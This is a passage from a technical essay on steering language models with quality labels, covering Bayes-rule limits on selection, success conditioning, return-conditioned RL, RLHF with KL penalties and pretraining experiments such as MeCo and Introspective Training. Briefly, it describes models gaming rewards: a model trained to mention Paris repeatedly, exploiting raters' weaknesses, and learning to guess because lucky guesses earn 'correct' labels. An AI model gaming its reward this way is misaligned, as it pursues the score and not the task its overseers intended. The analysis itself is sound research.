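P(B | g) = P(B) × P(g | B) / P(g)

If the labeller rarely passes bad text, P(g | B) is close to zero, and so is the share of bad documents among those with the label. A label can raise a class's share by at most a factor of 1/P(t), but no similar limit applies to how far it can lower one. Suppose 5% of documents are bad, and the label covers 1% of those and all the others. The label reduces the share of bad documents by a factor of 95. But it keeps 95% of the corpus, so it provides only 0.07 bits of selection and cannot make any kind of good document more than about 1.05 times as common.

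The toxicity result of Korbak and colleagues is an example. If we treat their average scores as probabilities, the good token cut the share of toxic text about thirteenfold but raised the share of harmless text only from 98.6% to 99.9%, a lift of 1.013, or 0.02 bits. If the token covered only about 5% of sentences, as one author recalled, its maximum lift was about 4.3 bits, so the experiment hardly tested that limit.

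Filters face the same limit. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compares three toxicity filters on C4, a large collection of web pages. The mildest kept 85% of the documents, the middle one 57% and the strictest 22%, so their ceilings on lift are 1.2, 1.8 and 4.5. Even the strictest filter could not have made a rare kind of good page five times as common.

### Several labels and graded labels

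Asking for several labels at once can provide more selection. If two labels each cover 5% of documents and are independent, one document in 400 carries both. The ceiling is then 400, or 8.6 bits, and the chance of the one-in-a-million output can rise to one in 2,500 if excellent documents carry both labels. Overlap between the labels lowers the ceiling. If half of the documents with one label also have the other, one document in 40 carries both, and the ceiling is 40.

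Four independent 5% labels would allow a lift of 160,000, enough to produce the one-in-a-million output 16% of the time. Only 6,250 documents in a billion would carry all four labels, but each label alone would cover 50 million, so a model could learn each one separately. It would then have to combine them correctly despite rarely having seen them together, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it can.

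Without steering, MANCELLE typically marks about a dozen labels as present in the next segment and about a dozen as absent. The probabilities it predicts for those labels are the P(t) of the formula, so they limit how much imposing a label could raise the probability of an output at that point in the text. If the model already predicts a label with 90% probability, imposing it can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 1.1, while for a label predicted with 1% probability the limit is 100.

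Grades work like single labels, and the share of documents in the top grade sets the maximum lift. Quark uses five equal groups, so its top token has a maximum lift of 5 in each round. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to grade documents from 1 to 5 overall and on five aspects: writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency. Its control text, which runs from "low" to "high", reflects only the overall grade. A label for top marks on all five aspects would be much more selective. If the grades were evenly spread and independent, only one document in 3,125 would earn it, for a maximum lift of 3,125, or 11.6 bits. The grades are probably far from independent, since expert writing also tends to be accurate and informative.

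Finer grades help only if the labeller can tell the best documents apart. In small, carefully chosen datasets, a judge's scores tend to bunch together, so the top grade may include too many documents. For such data, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare documents in pairs, with seven comparisons for each document. They used a standard statistical model of contests to convert the results into continuous scores, which they divided into five grades.

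They also trained models on written critiques of one or two sentences. Very few documents fit any particular critique, so in theory conditioning on one could raise the chance of an excellent output by a very large factor. But much of a critique's specificity may come from the document's subject, and selecting for subject doesn't improve quality.

### A good token for every segment

Labeling every segment can also select strongly. If half of all segments were good, independently of one another, only one ten-segment document in 1,024 would be good throughout, which allows up to 10 bits of selection. Segments in a real document are more alike in quality than this assumes, so they allow fewer bits.

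Placing a good token before each segment can produce different outputs from conditioning on the whole document being good. Consider 1,000 two-part documents, half with a safe opening and half with an ambitious one. All the openings are good, but a safe opening leads to a good ending 90% of the time and an ambitious opening only 10% of the time. That leaves 450 safe documents and 50 ambitious ones that are good throughout, so conditioning on the whole document yields an ambitious one 10% of the time. With a good token before each part, the model chooses an ambitious opening half the time, because half of the good openings are ambitious. The second good token then makes it write a good ending for either opening, so half of its outputs are ambitious.

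Let aᵢ be the probability that segment i is good, given the earlier segments. Forcing the good token multiplies the probability of each all-good document by 1/(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ). This factor is largest for documents whose early segments made good later segments unlikely. Conditioning on the whole document being good multiplies the probability of every all-good document by the same number, 1 divided by the share of documents that are all good. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the same distorting factor for models that must write in a fixed format.

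*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a simpler case. A model writes three random binary digits, and exactly one of them must be a 1. The valid sequences 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. If the program only blocks digits that would make a valid sequence impossible, the first digit is still a 1 half the time, so 100 has probability 1/2 and the others have probability 1/4 each.

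The distortion can help if the ambitious documents with good endings are the excellent ones. Forcing then makes excellent documents ten times as common, while conditioning on the whole document only doubles their frequency. But the model has to write good endings for openings that rarely had them in training, so it has few examples to learn from.

Forcing is worse when a good segment can belong to a failed document. A proof may start with a strategy that cannot work, yet every later line may be clear enough to earn a good token. A label for the whole proof would make that opening less likely. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains, exact conditioning must weight each possible next token by the probability of eventual success. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) finds a similar difference for temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, whereas sharpening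 the distribution over whole sequences favours tokens that have a few highly probable continuations.

Korbak and colleagues' Python models generate in the segment-by-segment way, since blocking the bad token before each line leaves the good one as the main alternative. Before the program blocks the bad token, the model's probability for the good token is its estimate of aᵢ. To correct the output, a developer could in principle generate several files, multiply these probabilities across the lines of each file, and pick one file with probability proportional to its product. With enough files, this approximates conditioning on every line being good.

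### Labels compared with repeated sampling

A developer without a model trained on labels can get the same distribution by sampling from an ordinary model until an output passes the labeller's check. If 5% of outputs pass, this takes 20 draws on average. A model that has learned the label exactly needs only one, so the label reduces the average number of draws per output by a factor of 1/P(t), where P(t) is the fraction of the ordinary model's outputs that pass.

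The same factor applies when the target is rarer than the label. Given a reliable test for the one-in-a-million output, finding one takes an average of 50,000 draws with the label, compared with a million without it. A 95% chance of finding at least one still takes about 150,000 draws with the label, down from about 3 million.

Theoretical work on best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leads to similar numbers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that the required N grows roughly in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which rises as optimal responses from the base model become rarer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) compares a model with a better one that is at most M times as likely to give any particular response. With 2M × ln(1/ε) draws, the original model can come within ε of the better model's average score,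 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 5% label corresponds to an M of about 20, so about 185 draws from the unlabelled model are guaranteed to come within 0.01 of the labelled model's average score, though fewer are often enough.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers how much computation it would take to sample in this way to build a quantilizer, a system that draws at random from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws. The post concludes that the gain in bits is small for the computation required, and that a larger model trained for longer would probably be a better use of resources. A commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the repeated sampling. Labelled pretraining avoids it in much the same way, but the number of labelled documents the model can learn from halves with each extra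 bit.

Labelling also takes computation, but the developer does it only once. Cui and colleagues count about 6N operations per token for training a model with N parameters, and 2N per token when the model reads or writes. A judge as large as the model being trained can therefore label a corpus with about a third of the computation of one training pass, ignoring the text of the labels. For a 5% label, repeated sampling takes 20 generations and 20 checks per accepted output, while the labelled model takes one generation, saving 39 passes. Labelling a trillion tokens would save as much computation as it used after the model had written about 26 billion tokens of output, which a widely used model would soon do. With a smaller labeller, the model would need to write less to reach that point.

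Unlike a label, repeated sampling ensures that every output it returns has passed the check, and it lets a developer change the standard at any time without retraining. Cui and colleagues note that their labels stay fixed throughout training, even though distinctions that were useful early on may become less informative as the model improves. Developers can also combine the two methods. AlphaCode's developers asked the model for correct solutions and then tested the samples.

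### Models that learn the labels imperfectly

The formula for P(E | t) is exact for the labelled corpus, including the effect of labelling mistakes. It describes a trained model's outputs only if the model has learned the corpus's conditional distribution exactly. The saving of 1/P(t) draws and the equivalence with repeated sampling depend on the same condition.

Most results in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) also assume exact learning, but one allows for error. For text generation, the model's success rate differs from the rate under exact learning by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction error on successful outputs, in natural-log units per output. The same argument applies to the probability of any set of outputs, including E.

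This guarantee is weak for rare outputs. An excess error of only 0.01 for a whole document still permits a difference of 7 percentage points in an output's probability, so the guarantee is useless for an output whose correct probability is one in 50,000. A model could make that output a thousand times too rare, and its training loss would rise by only about 0.0001 per document.

A labelled model can also do better than the corpus frequencies imply, for example by combining good features that no single document had. Its lift over a separately trained, unlabelled model can then exceed 1/P(t), but its lift over its own outputs with labels drawn at their natural frequencies cannot. If a label on 5% of documents leads to excellent outputs half the time, the same model must produce them at least 2.5% of the time when it draws labels at those frequencies. Excellent outputs would no longer be rare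 for that model even without the top label, so much of the gain would have to come from greater ability rather than selection by the label.

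## Imitating successful outputs compared with choosing the best action

A model trained with quality labels and prompted with the top label imitates the training examples that received that label, rather than searching for the output most likely to receive it. Russo calls this kind of imitation success conditioning, which means collecting many attempts, selecting the ones that succeeded, and imitating how the data-generating policy acted in them. Maximising success would instead mean always taking the action most likely to succeed.

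Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the original policy takes action a in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of eventual success after that action, and V(s) the average chance of success in that situation. Bayes' rule then gives the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

The factor Q/V is the lift of a single action, so it cannot exceed 1/V. A policy that maximises success can exceed this limit because it puts all its probability on the action with the highest Q, even if the original policy almost never took it.

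### A gain of 0.00005

Russo's simplest example is a gambling machine with two arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The original policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Of its successes, 49.5% come from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so the success-conditioned policy pulls the arms in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 50.005%, a gain of 0.005 percentage points. Always pulling the better arm would gain 0.5 percentage points, a hundred times as much.

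More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes the frequencies are known exactly. Enough data makes it easy to tell which arm is better, but a model that imitates successes still chooses the worse arm almost as often when the two success rates are close. If the arms succeeded 10% and 90% of the time, the same procedure would raise the success rate from 50% to 82%.

### What success conditioning optimises

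Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation s:

A(s, π₊) / V(s) = χ²(π₊, π₀) = I(s)

- **Relative improvement**, A(s, π₊) / V(s), is the proportional rise in the chance of success if π₊ chooses the next action and the original policy chooses the rest.
- **Policy change**, χ²(π₊, π₀), is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. To calculate it, take the proportional change in each action's probability, square it, and average over the original policy's choices.
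- **Action-influence**, I(s), measures how much the original policy's choice of action affects success. It is the variance of Q across those choices, divided by V².

For the two-armed machine, each arm's success rate is 1% above or below the average, and the probability of choosing each arm changes by 1%. All three quantities are therefore 0.01², or 0.0001. If the arms pay out 10% and 90% of the time, all three are 0.64.

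The equality follows from the formula for π₊, which implies that the proportional change in an action's probability, π₊/π₀ − 1, equals the action's proportional advantage, Q/V − 1. Policy change is the average square of the first quantity and action-influence is the average square of the second, so they are equal. Relative improvement is the average proportional advantage over the new policy's choices, which works out to the same average square.

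The theorem also identifies the optimisation problem that success conditioning solves. It is a trust-region problem, which means improving a policy as much as possible without moving it too far from the original:

maximise Σ d(s) × A(s, π)

subject to Σ d⁺(s) × χ²(π, π₀) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) × I(s)

Here d(s) is how often the original policy visits situation s per attempt, and d⁺(s) is how often it does so in successful attempts. The objective estimates how much a small change in policy increases success. For a given amount of change, the increase is largest when each action's probability changes in proportion to its advantage, as it does in π₊. In most trust-region methods the developer chooses how far the policy may move, whereas in success conditioning the limit is set by the action-influence in the data.

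Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. When it fails, the policy barely changes. To detect this, Russo suggests comparing the action probabilities of the original and conditioned policies in situations from past successes, which requires no new attempts or labels. With a labelled language model, the developer could compare next-token probabilities with and without the label. A small difference would mean that the label can do little, though a large one guarantees improvement only if the model has learned the label accurately.

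### Why rare actions gain little

Many reinforcement learning methods instead limit how much the policy changes by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's choices. Raising a rare action's probability from δ to a much larger p adds about p²/δ to the chi-squared divergence, but only about p × ln(p/δ) to the KL divergence. For a fixed limit, the highest probability the action can reach therefore scales as √δ under chi-squared and as 1/ln(1/δ) under KL. With a limit of 1, a one-in-a-million action can reach a probability of about 0.1% under chi-squared and about 9.5% under KL.

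However, the budget in success conditioning is not fixed. If the rare action is the only one that ever succeeds, action-influence is enormous, and the new policy always takes that action. If the rare action always succeeds but the alternatives succeed half the time, its probability only doubles, to two in a million. A rare, excellent output likewise gains little probability when its label also covers many merely decent ones.

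### When success was luck

Conditioning on success does not distinguish attempts that succeeded through a good choice from those that succeeded by luck. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns 0, while another always returns 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always chooses the first action, because every attempt that returned 100 did so, and its average return is 1 instead of 10.

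Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game where a safe action and a risky one can earn the same return. Of the three actions available, the safe one always returns 1. The risky one returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 still chooses the risky action a third of the time and averages −0.17. A return-conditioned model they tested on such a game averaged −0.02, where the best possible score was 1.

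These failures don't contradict Russo's guarantee, which covers only the event the label records. Conditioning on a return of 100 makes that return more likely but lowers the average return. To apply the guarantee to average return, one can rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and mark each attempt as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, which gives what Russo calls a faithful label.

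Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which a policy comes close to the return it is asked for. The data must include that return with probability at least α from every starting point. The environment must be nearly deterministic, with each step departing from its usual result with probability at most ε. And the user must subtract each reward from the target, as in Decision Transformer. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then at most:

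ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a deterministic environment, ε and the shortfall are both zero. Otherwise, the shortfall can be larger when the target return is rarer. With one step and ε of 0.1%, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.01 for a return that 10% of attempts reach, and about 0.1 for one that 1% reach.

Conditioning on a different target does not always help. Suppose the only available targets are success and failure. The better of two actions succeeds 90% of the time, but the original policy takes it only 10% of the time. The worse action succeeds 10% of the time, and the policy takes it the other 90%. Each action then produces half of the successes, so a policy conditioned on success takes each action half the time. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always taking the better action would raise it to 90%.

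Even without randomness, a high target can require an impractical amount of data. In one deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the targets that favour the right first action occur in fewer than one in ten billion attempts when the task has 20 steps. Dynamic programming avoids this requirement by estimating the value of individual steps and combining the estimates. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, relax the third condition and reset the target at each step to the best return that the data contain from that step onward.

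### Taking luck out of the label

Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a goal can reliably reach it only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal gives no extra information about the environment's random events. They therefore group attempts by a learned code that describes the policy's behaviour but does not help predict those events, and label each attempt with its group's average return. With this label, their model scored 1 on the gambling game and 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048, where ordinary return conditioning scored 0.57.

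Yang and colleagues also replace the return with a learned code z for the attempt's future. z must carry no information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and the current action already give. In the example above, z could record that the policy gambled, but not that it won. To act, the system samples many values of z, estimates the average return for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. If the model makes no errors, the estimate for each z equals the average return the system gets when it acts on that z.

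The new method did about as well as Decision Transformer on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways, when the training data was fairly good. When 70% of the actions in the data were random, the new method still learned reasonable policies, while Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation. But part of the new method's gain comes from estimating values and picking the highest, which pure conditioning does not do.

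### Raising the threshold for success

Developers often define success as a score above some threshold, and Russo uses a machine with 100 arms to examine where to set that threshold. The rewards lie between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often near 0 or 1. The original policy pulls all the arms equally often.

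The table simplifies the example by giving the 99 ordinary arms the same distribution, in the middle of Russo's range:

| What counts as success | Ordinary arm succeeds | Special arm succeeds | Chance of pulling the special arm afterwards | Average reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 50% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
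| Reward above 0.99 | 6% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the faithful label because the reliable arm nearly always clears it and the erratic arms usually don't. At 0.99, the erratic arms clear the threshold more often than the reliable arm does, and conditioning makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

Russo's general formula separates the two effects. Replacing a faithful label with a substitute multiplies the improvement at each step by √(Ĩ/I) × C. Here Ĩ and I are the action-influence under the substitute and faithful labels, and C is the correlation between the advantages the two labels assign to the actions. Raising the threshold usually increases the first factor, but it can also lower C and eventually make it negative. In the simplified example, C is 1 at a threshold of 0.8 and −1 at 0.99. A very selective quality label carries the same risk if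 some outputs have erratic scores.

### Luck in text generation

Text generation avoids the problem of a random environment, because choosing a token just adds it to the text. If the verdict depends only on the finished text, a text that passed once will always pass. A model that has learned the label exactly therefore succeeds every time, even if only 5% of the original outputs passed. The 0.00005 gain is a poor guide to this case. If we treat the whole text as one action, action-influence is 0.95/0.05, or 19, which equals the relative improvement from 5% to 100%.

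Outcomes become random again when the model interacts with people or tools. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with random environments, since the model doesn't control the other person's replies. It also doesn't control the results of a web search or a software tool. If a conversation went well because the user was patient, a label for its outcome partly reflects the user's patience.

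Noisy judges have a similar effect. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which pairs of human annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. When verdicts vary this much, a "good" label depends partly on who judged the text. If two styles of answer pass 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, choosing between them is the same problem as Russo's two-armed machine.

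Conditioning a model on accurate correctness labels can still lead it to guess, because lucky guesses are also labeled correct. Suppose a model answers four-option questions and a checker labels whole answers correct or incorrect. In 20% of attempts, the model reasons carefully and is right 90% of the time. In the rest, it guesses and is right 25% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 38%, and 53% of its correct answers are guesses. A model trained on these attempts and conditioned on "correct" can learn which option to pick for questions in its training data. On new questions, its guesses are no better than before, because not knowing the answer has the same effect as randomness in the environment. It would reason carefully 47% of the time and reach an accuracy of about 56%, compared with 90% if it always reasoned carefully.

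### Conditioning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers more often improve language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than by conditioning on quality labels. In RLHF, they train a reward model to predict people's preferences between pairs of outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the two methods are different in kind.

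In the forum post *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, Steiner argues that RLHF trains something like an agent that steers text towards favoured outcomes, while conditioning trains a model of how highly rated text is distributed. He therefore expects conditioning to preserve more variety, and to exploit raters' weaknesses less if the user asks for a score that people regularly achieve. A commenter replied that both methods produce a model that assigns probabilities to next tokens, and that reinforcement learning does not inherently make the result an agent. The commenter added that one OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated samples also seemed to have lost variety.

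The mathematics supports part of each position. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, and maximises:

J(π) = average reward r(x) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that the best possible model under this objective is:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is constant, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero.

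By Bayes' rule, a model conditioned on the label "good" has the distribution π₀(x) × P(good | x) / P(good). RLHF has the same target distribution if the reward is r(x) = β × ln P(good | x). When β is 1, this reward is the logarithm of the probability that the text earns the label.

### Where the two methods part

Suppose we keep that reward, ln P(good | x), and lower β. The optimum becomes proportional to π₀(x) × P(good | x)^(1/β). When 1/β is a whole number, this is the same as conditioning on that many independent judges all calling the text good. The table applies this to the two-armed machine, and to an excellent output that occurs once in a million samples and always passes a judge who passes any other text 5% of the time:

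| β | Equivalent number of judges | Chance of pulling the better arm | Share of excellent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary conditioning) | 1 | 50.5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 51.0% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 52.5% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 88.1% | almost 100% |

In principle, RLHF can therefore make excellent outputs typical where a single label cannot, but only if the judge's mistakes are random. If the same 5% of ordinary texts always pass and the rest never do, P(good | x) is either 1 or 0, so raising it to a power changes nothing and excellent outputs stay at 1 in 50,000 for every β.

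A plain reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing behaves differently. If 5% of the original texts pass and β is 1, passing texts make up only 12.5% of the optimal distribution. At a β of 0.1 they make up 99.9%, and as β falls further, the distribution approaches that of the original model conditioned on passing. With no KL penalty, any mixture of passing texts is optimal, including one text repeated forever. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper, illustrates this with a model rewarded for mentioning Paris. One mention earned the full reward, but training produced a model that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

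The methods also treat luck differently. In the gambling examples, reinforcement learning averages the reward over wins and losses, so with a weak enough penalty it nearly always takes the safe action. Conditioning on a high return counts only the wins. In the multiple-choice example, reinforcement learning would also favour careful reasoning, because guesses on new questions earn less on average.

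The two methods can produce different models even when they have the same target. Training on labelled text minimises the KL divergence of the model from the target, averaged over the target's texts, so it heavily penalises missing any kind of text that the target contains. RLHF averages over the model's own texts, so it mainly penalises writing text that is improbable under the target. A model too limited to match the target exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability widely under the first method and concentrate it on fewer kinds of text under the second, which gives some support to Steiner's claim about variety.

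The Bayesian result also describes only the end point of training with an explicit penalty. In practice, developers may stop training early or use an algorithm that limits each update. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the exact result probably does not hold for these indirect limits, though it may still be a useful guide. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

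Russo also finds that if a model repeatedly generates fresh attempts and takes one small training step towards imitating the successful ones, each step points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that directly increases the success rate. Training on a fixed labelled corpus differs because the model keeps imitating the same old successes even as it changes. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies what happens over repeated rounds.

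Imitating successful outputs and choosing the best action can have the same optimum and even take the same training steps, so it is too strong to say that the first trains a predictor and the second an agent. In practice, they differ in how strongly they favour high scores, whether they average over chance outcomes, and whether they keep learning from their own outputs.

In the forum discussion of the Bayesian account, two commenters differed on whether developers should want the stronger method. One argued that the best action is usually not random, so a model should give the output that looks best, and the reward should include variety if users need it. The other expected that feedback on hard tasks, such as telling the truth, might never be reliable enough for that, and saw staying close to existing text as protection against exploiting errors in that feedback. The first argument seems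 stronger for tasks with a dependable check, such as formal proofs, and the second for tasks where the only check is a person's impression of quality.

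## Whether quality labels make language models more capable

Quality labels can raise benchmark scores in two ways. During training, a label accounts for some of the differences between documents, which may help the model learn more from the text itself and become more capable even without a label. At test time, giving the model the best label leads it to imitate the better documents it was trained on, which brings out ability it already has.

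To separate the effect of training with labels from the effect of supplying one at test time, researchers need three scores: an ordinary model's, a label-trained model's without a label, and that same model's with the best label. The difference between the first two scores measures the first effect, and the difference between the last two measures the second. The ordinary model should also be tested with the label, because a phrase like "high quality" might help any model.

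### Learning faster from labelled text

Gao and colleagues' web-address experiment allows this separation. Their method, metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo), labels each document with its site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses unlabelled documents. The loss covers only the document's tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the domain name.

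The main models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. On ten tests, with five worked examples in each prompt and no address, the ordinary model averaged 55.7 and the MeCo model 56.7. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the claim is that MeCo needs 33% less data. The researchers then added an invented address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. This raised the MeCo model to 57.2 but the ordinary model only to 55.8. About two-thirds of the 1.5-point gain from 55.7 to 57.2 therefore came from better learning, and a third from the address.

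Without a cooldown, the model averaged only 50.3 when tested without addresses. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents evenly throughout training worked nearly as well as the cooldown, with an average of 56.4.

Each score comes from a single training run and 1,000 questions per test, so half a point is about 50 questions out of 10,000. But MeCo also helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three corpora, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The data saving sounds more impressive than the one-point gain because, at this stage, the ordinary model needed 50% more tokens to improve by one point.

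Nobody has established why the method works. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise what it learns more clearly. The labels don't need to be meaningful, since hashed addresses also worked, but they seem to need to group sources fairly finely, because address endings such as "org" gave a score of only 56.2.

### Coarse and fine quality scores

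Quality labels did less well than web addresses in a direct comparison. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Throughout training, 90% of the text had a label and 10% had an empty one. The quality label was a classifier's estimate of educational value from 0 to 5, but it had only three values because the corpus leaves out pages that score below 3.

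The quality-score model averaged 46.6 on nine tests when given an empty label, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model and 47.8 for a model trained with full web addresses. Writing "Quality Score: 5" before the questions raised the quality-score model's average to 47.0. Most of that gain came from one test of common-sense questions, where its score rose from 41.0 to 44.3 but stayed below the ordinary model's 45.1.

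Even the web addresses helped much less when the prompt contained no worked examples (46.9 against 46.7). The team also could not reproduce MeCo's benefit, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

Six months later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) kept the same setup in *Beyond URLs* but used a finer quality score. They multiplied the classifier's raw score by ten and dropped the decimals, which gave scores from 25 to 50. The label now had 26 possible values instead of three, so it could carry up to 4.7 bits per document instead of 1.6. The resulting model averaged 47.3 with an empty label, and after 60 billion tokens it matched the ordinary model's final result at 100 billion.

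The two findings are compatible, because the November paper again gives 46.6 for the three-level score. The documents and the classifier stayed the same, and only the precision of the label changed. Fan and colleagues propose that finer distinctions help a model represent what a document contains. Their evidence is that a small classifier could identify a document's topic from the model's internal activity slightly more accurately when the model had been trained with fine scores.

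Other results in the paper make that explanation less certain. Adding five meaningless tokens, the same for every document, raised the average to 47.1, two-thirds of the gain from the fine score. The model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it may have learned some of the quality information on its own. When the score came after the document, so that the model had to predict it, the coarse score did better than the fine one (47.1 against 46.8).

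The team averaged three runs for each setup that beat ordinary training, but apparently had only one run each for the ordinary model and the three-level score. Much of the gap between the coarse and fine scores comes from a common-sense test on which the coarse model did unusually badly. The fine score's gain over the ordinary model is more convincing because it appears on eight of the nine tests, but it averages only 0.6 points. Adding web addresses to the fine scores sped up early learning but didn't improve the final result.

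A faster fall in training error is also weak evidence of faster learning. The end of a web address often summarises the page, so a model can lower its error by copying words from it. In the November experiments, a model given only this part of the address lowered its error almost as quickly as one given the full address, but it averaged 46.9 on the tests, while the other averaged 47.7.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 196 billion parameters, that trained with a readable line before each document giving its type, language, domain and source. The developers used quality grades separately, to select the data. They dropped the two lowest of five tiers of web text and drew more heavily on the higher ones. They report no comparison with a version that lacked the source labels, so their choice shows their confidence in the method but not how much it helped.

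### Introspective Training

The largest reported gains come from Introspective Training, which Cui and colleagues developed at NVIDIA. The judge is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. It grades a document on the five aspects, then assigns an overall grade directly instead of calculating one by formula. The training text starts with either that grade, in words such as "[medium-high]", or the judge's critique. Unlike in MeCo, the pretraining loss includes the label, so the model also learns to predict it.

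The main models had 7.5 billion parameters and trained on about 106 billion tokens of web text, science, mathematics and code. In most of these runs, only two collections of mathematics and code, about 22% of the training tokens, had quality labels. For models trained from scratch, labels raised the average score on eight tests from 43.1 to 48.7. The four mathematics and programming tests accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. The score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2, while the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

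When the researchers instead started from a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens, the average rose from 46.8 to 53.1. The ordinary model could also use whichever of the five labels suited it best, or none, so the wording of the labels does not explain the gap. The labelled model's scores depended strongly on the label. MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP short Python tasks:

| Label supplied | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of all eight tests |
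|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Without a label, the model averaged exactly the same as the ordinary model, so the whole gain appeared when the label was present. This is the opposite of the earlier pattern, in which most of the gain came from training. Scores are comparable only within a row:

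| Experiment | Ordinary model | Trained with labels, tested without | Trained and tested with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, web domains | 55.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2025, web addresses | 46.7 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Fan and colleagues, May 2025, three-level score | 46.7 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Fan and colleagues, November 2025, two-digit score | 46.7 | 47.3 | – |
| Cui and colleagues, five grades | 46.8 | 46.8 | 53.1 |

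The test without a label may underestimate what the last model had learned. The model was trained on plenty of unlabelled text, but the two collections of mathematics and code were always labelled. A final training phase without labels, as in MeCo, would have made the test fairer.

The grades also partly act as source labels. Only two collections carried them, so any grade prompts the model to write like those collections. That could explain why even "[low]" raised MBPP from 52.1 to 61.5, as much as any other label. The grade itself clearly mattered in mathematics, where changing "[low]" to "[high]" doubled the GSM8K score. But "[high]" was not the best label on average, and on each of the two programming tests, a lower grade did better.

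In a separate experiment on code alone, Cui and colleagues sorted the failed programs by type of error. The best label raised the share of HumanEval programs that passed from 37.5% to 44.8%. The share that crashed on an undefined name fell from 14.7% to 3.1%, while the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 42.7% to 45.2%. The label seems mostly to have prevented one kind of crash, which is useful but weak evidence of better problem-solving.

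### Choosing the label after seeing the scores

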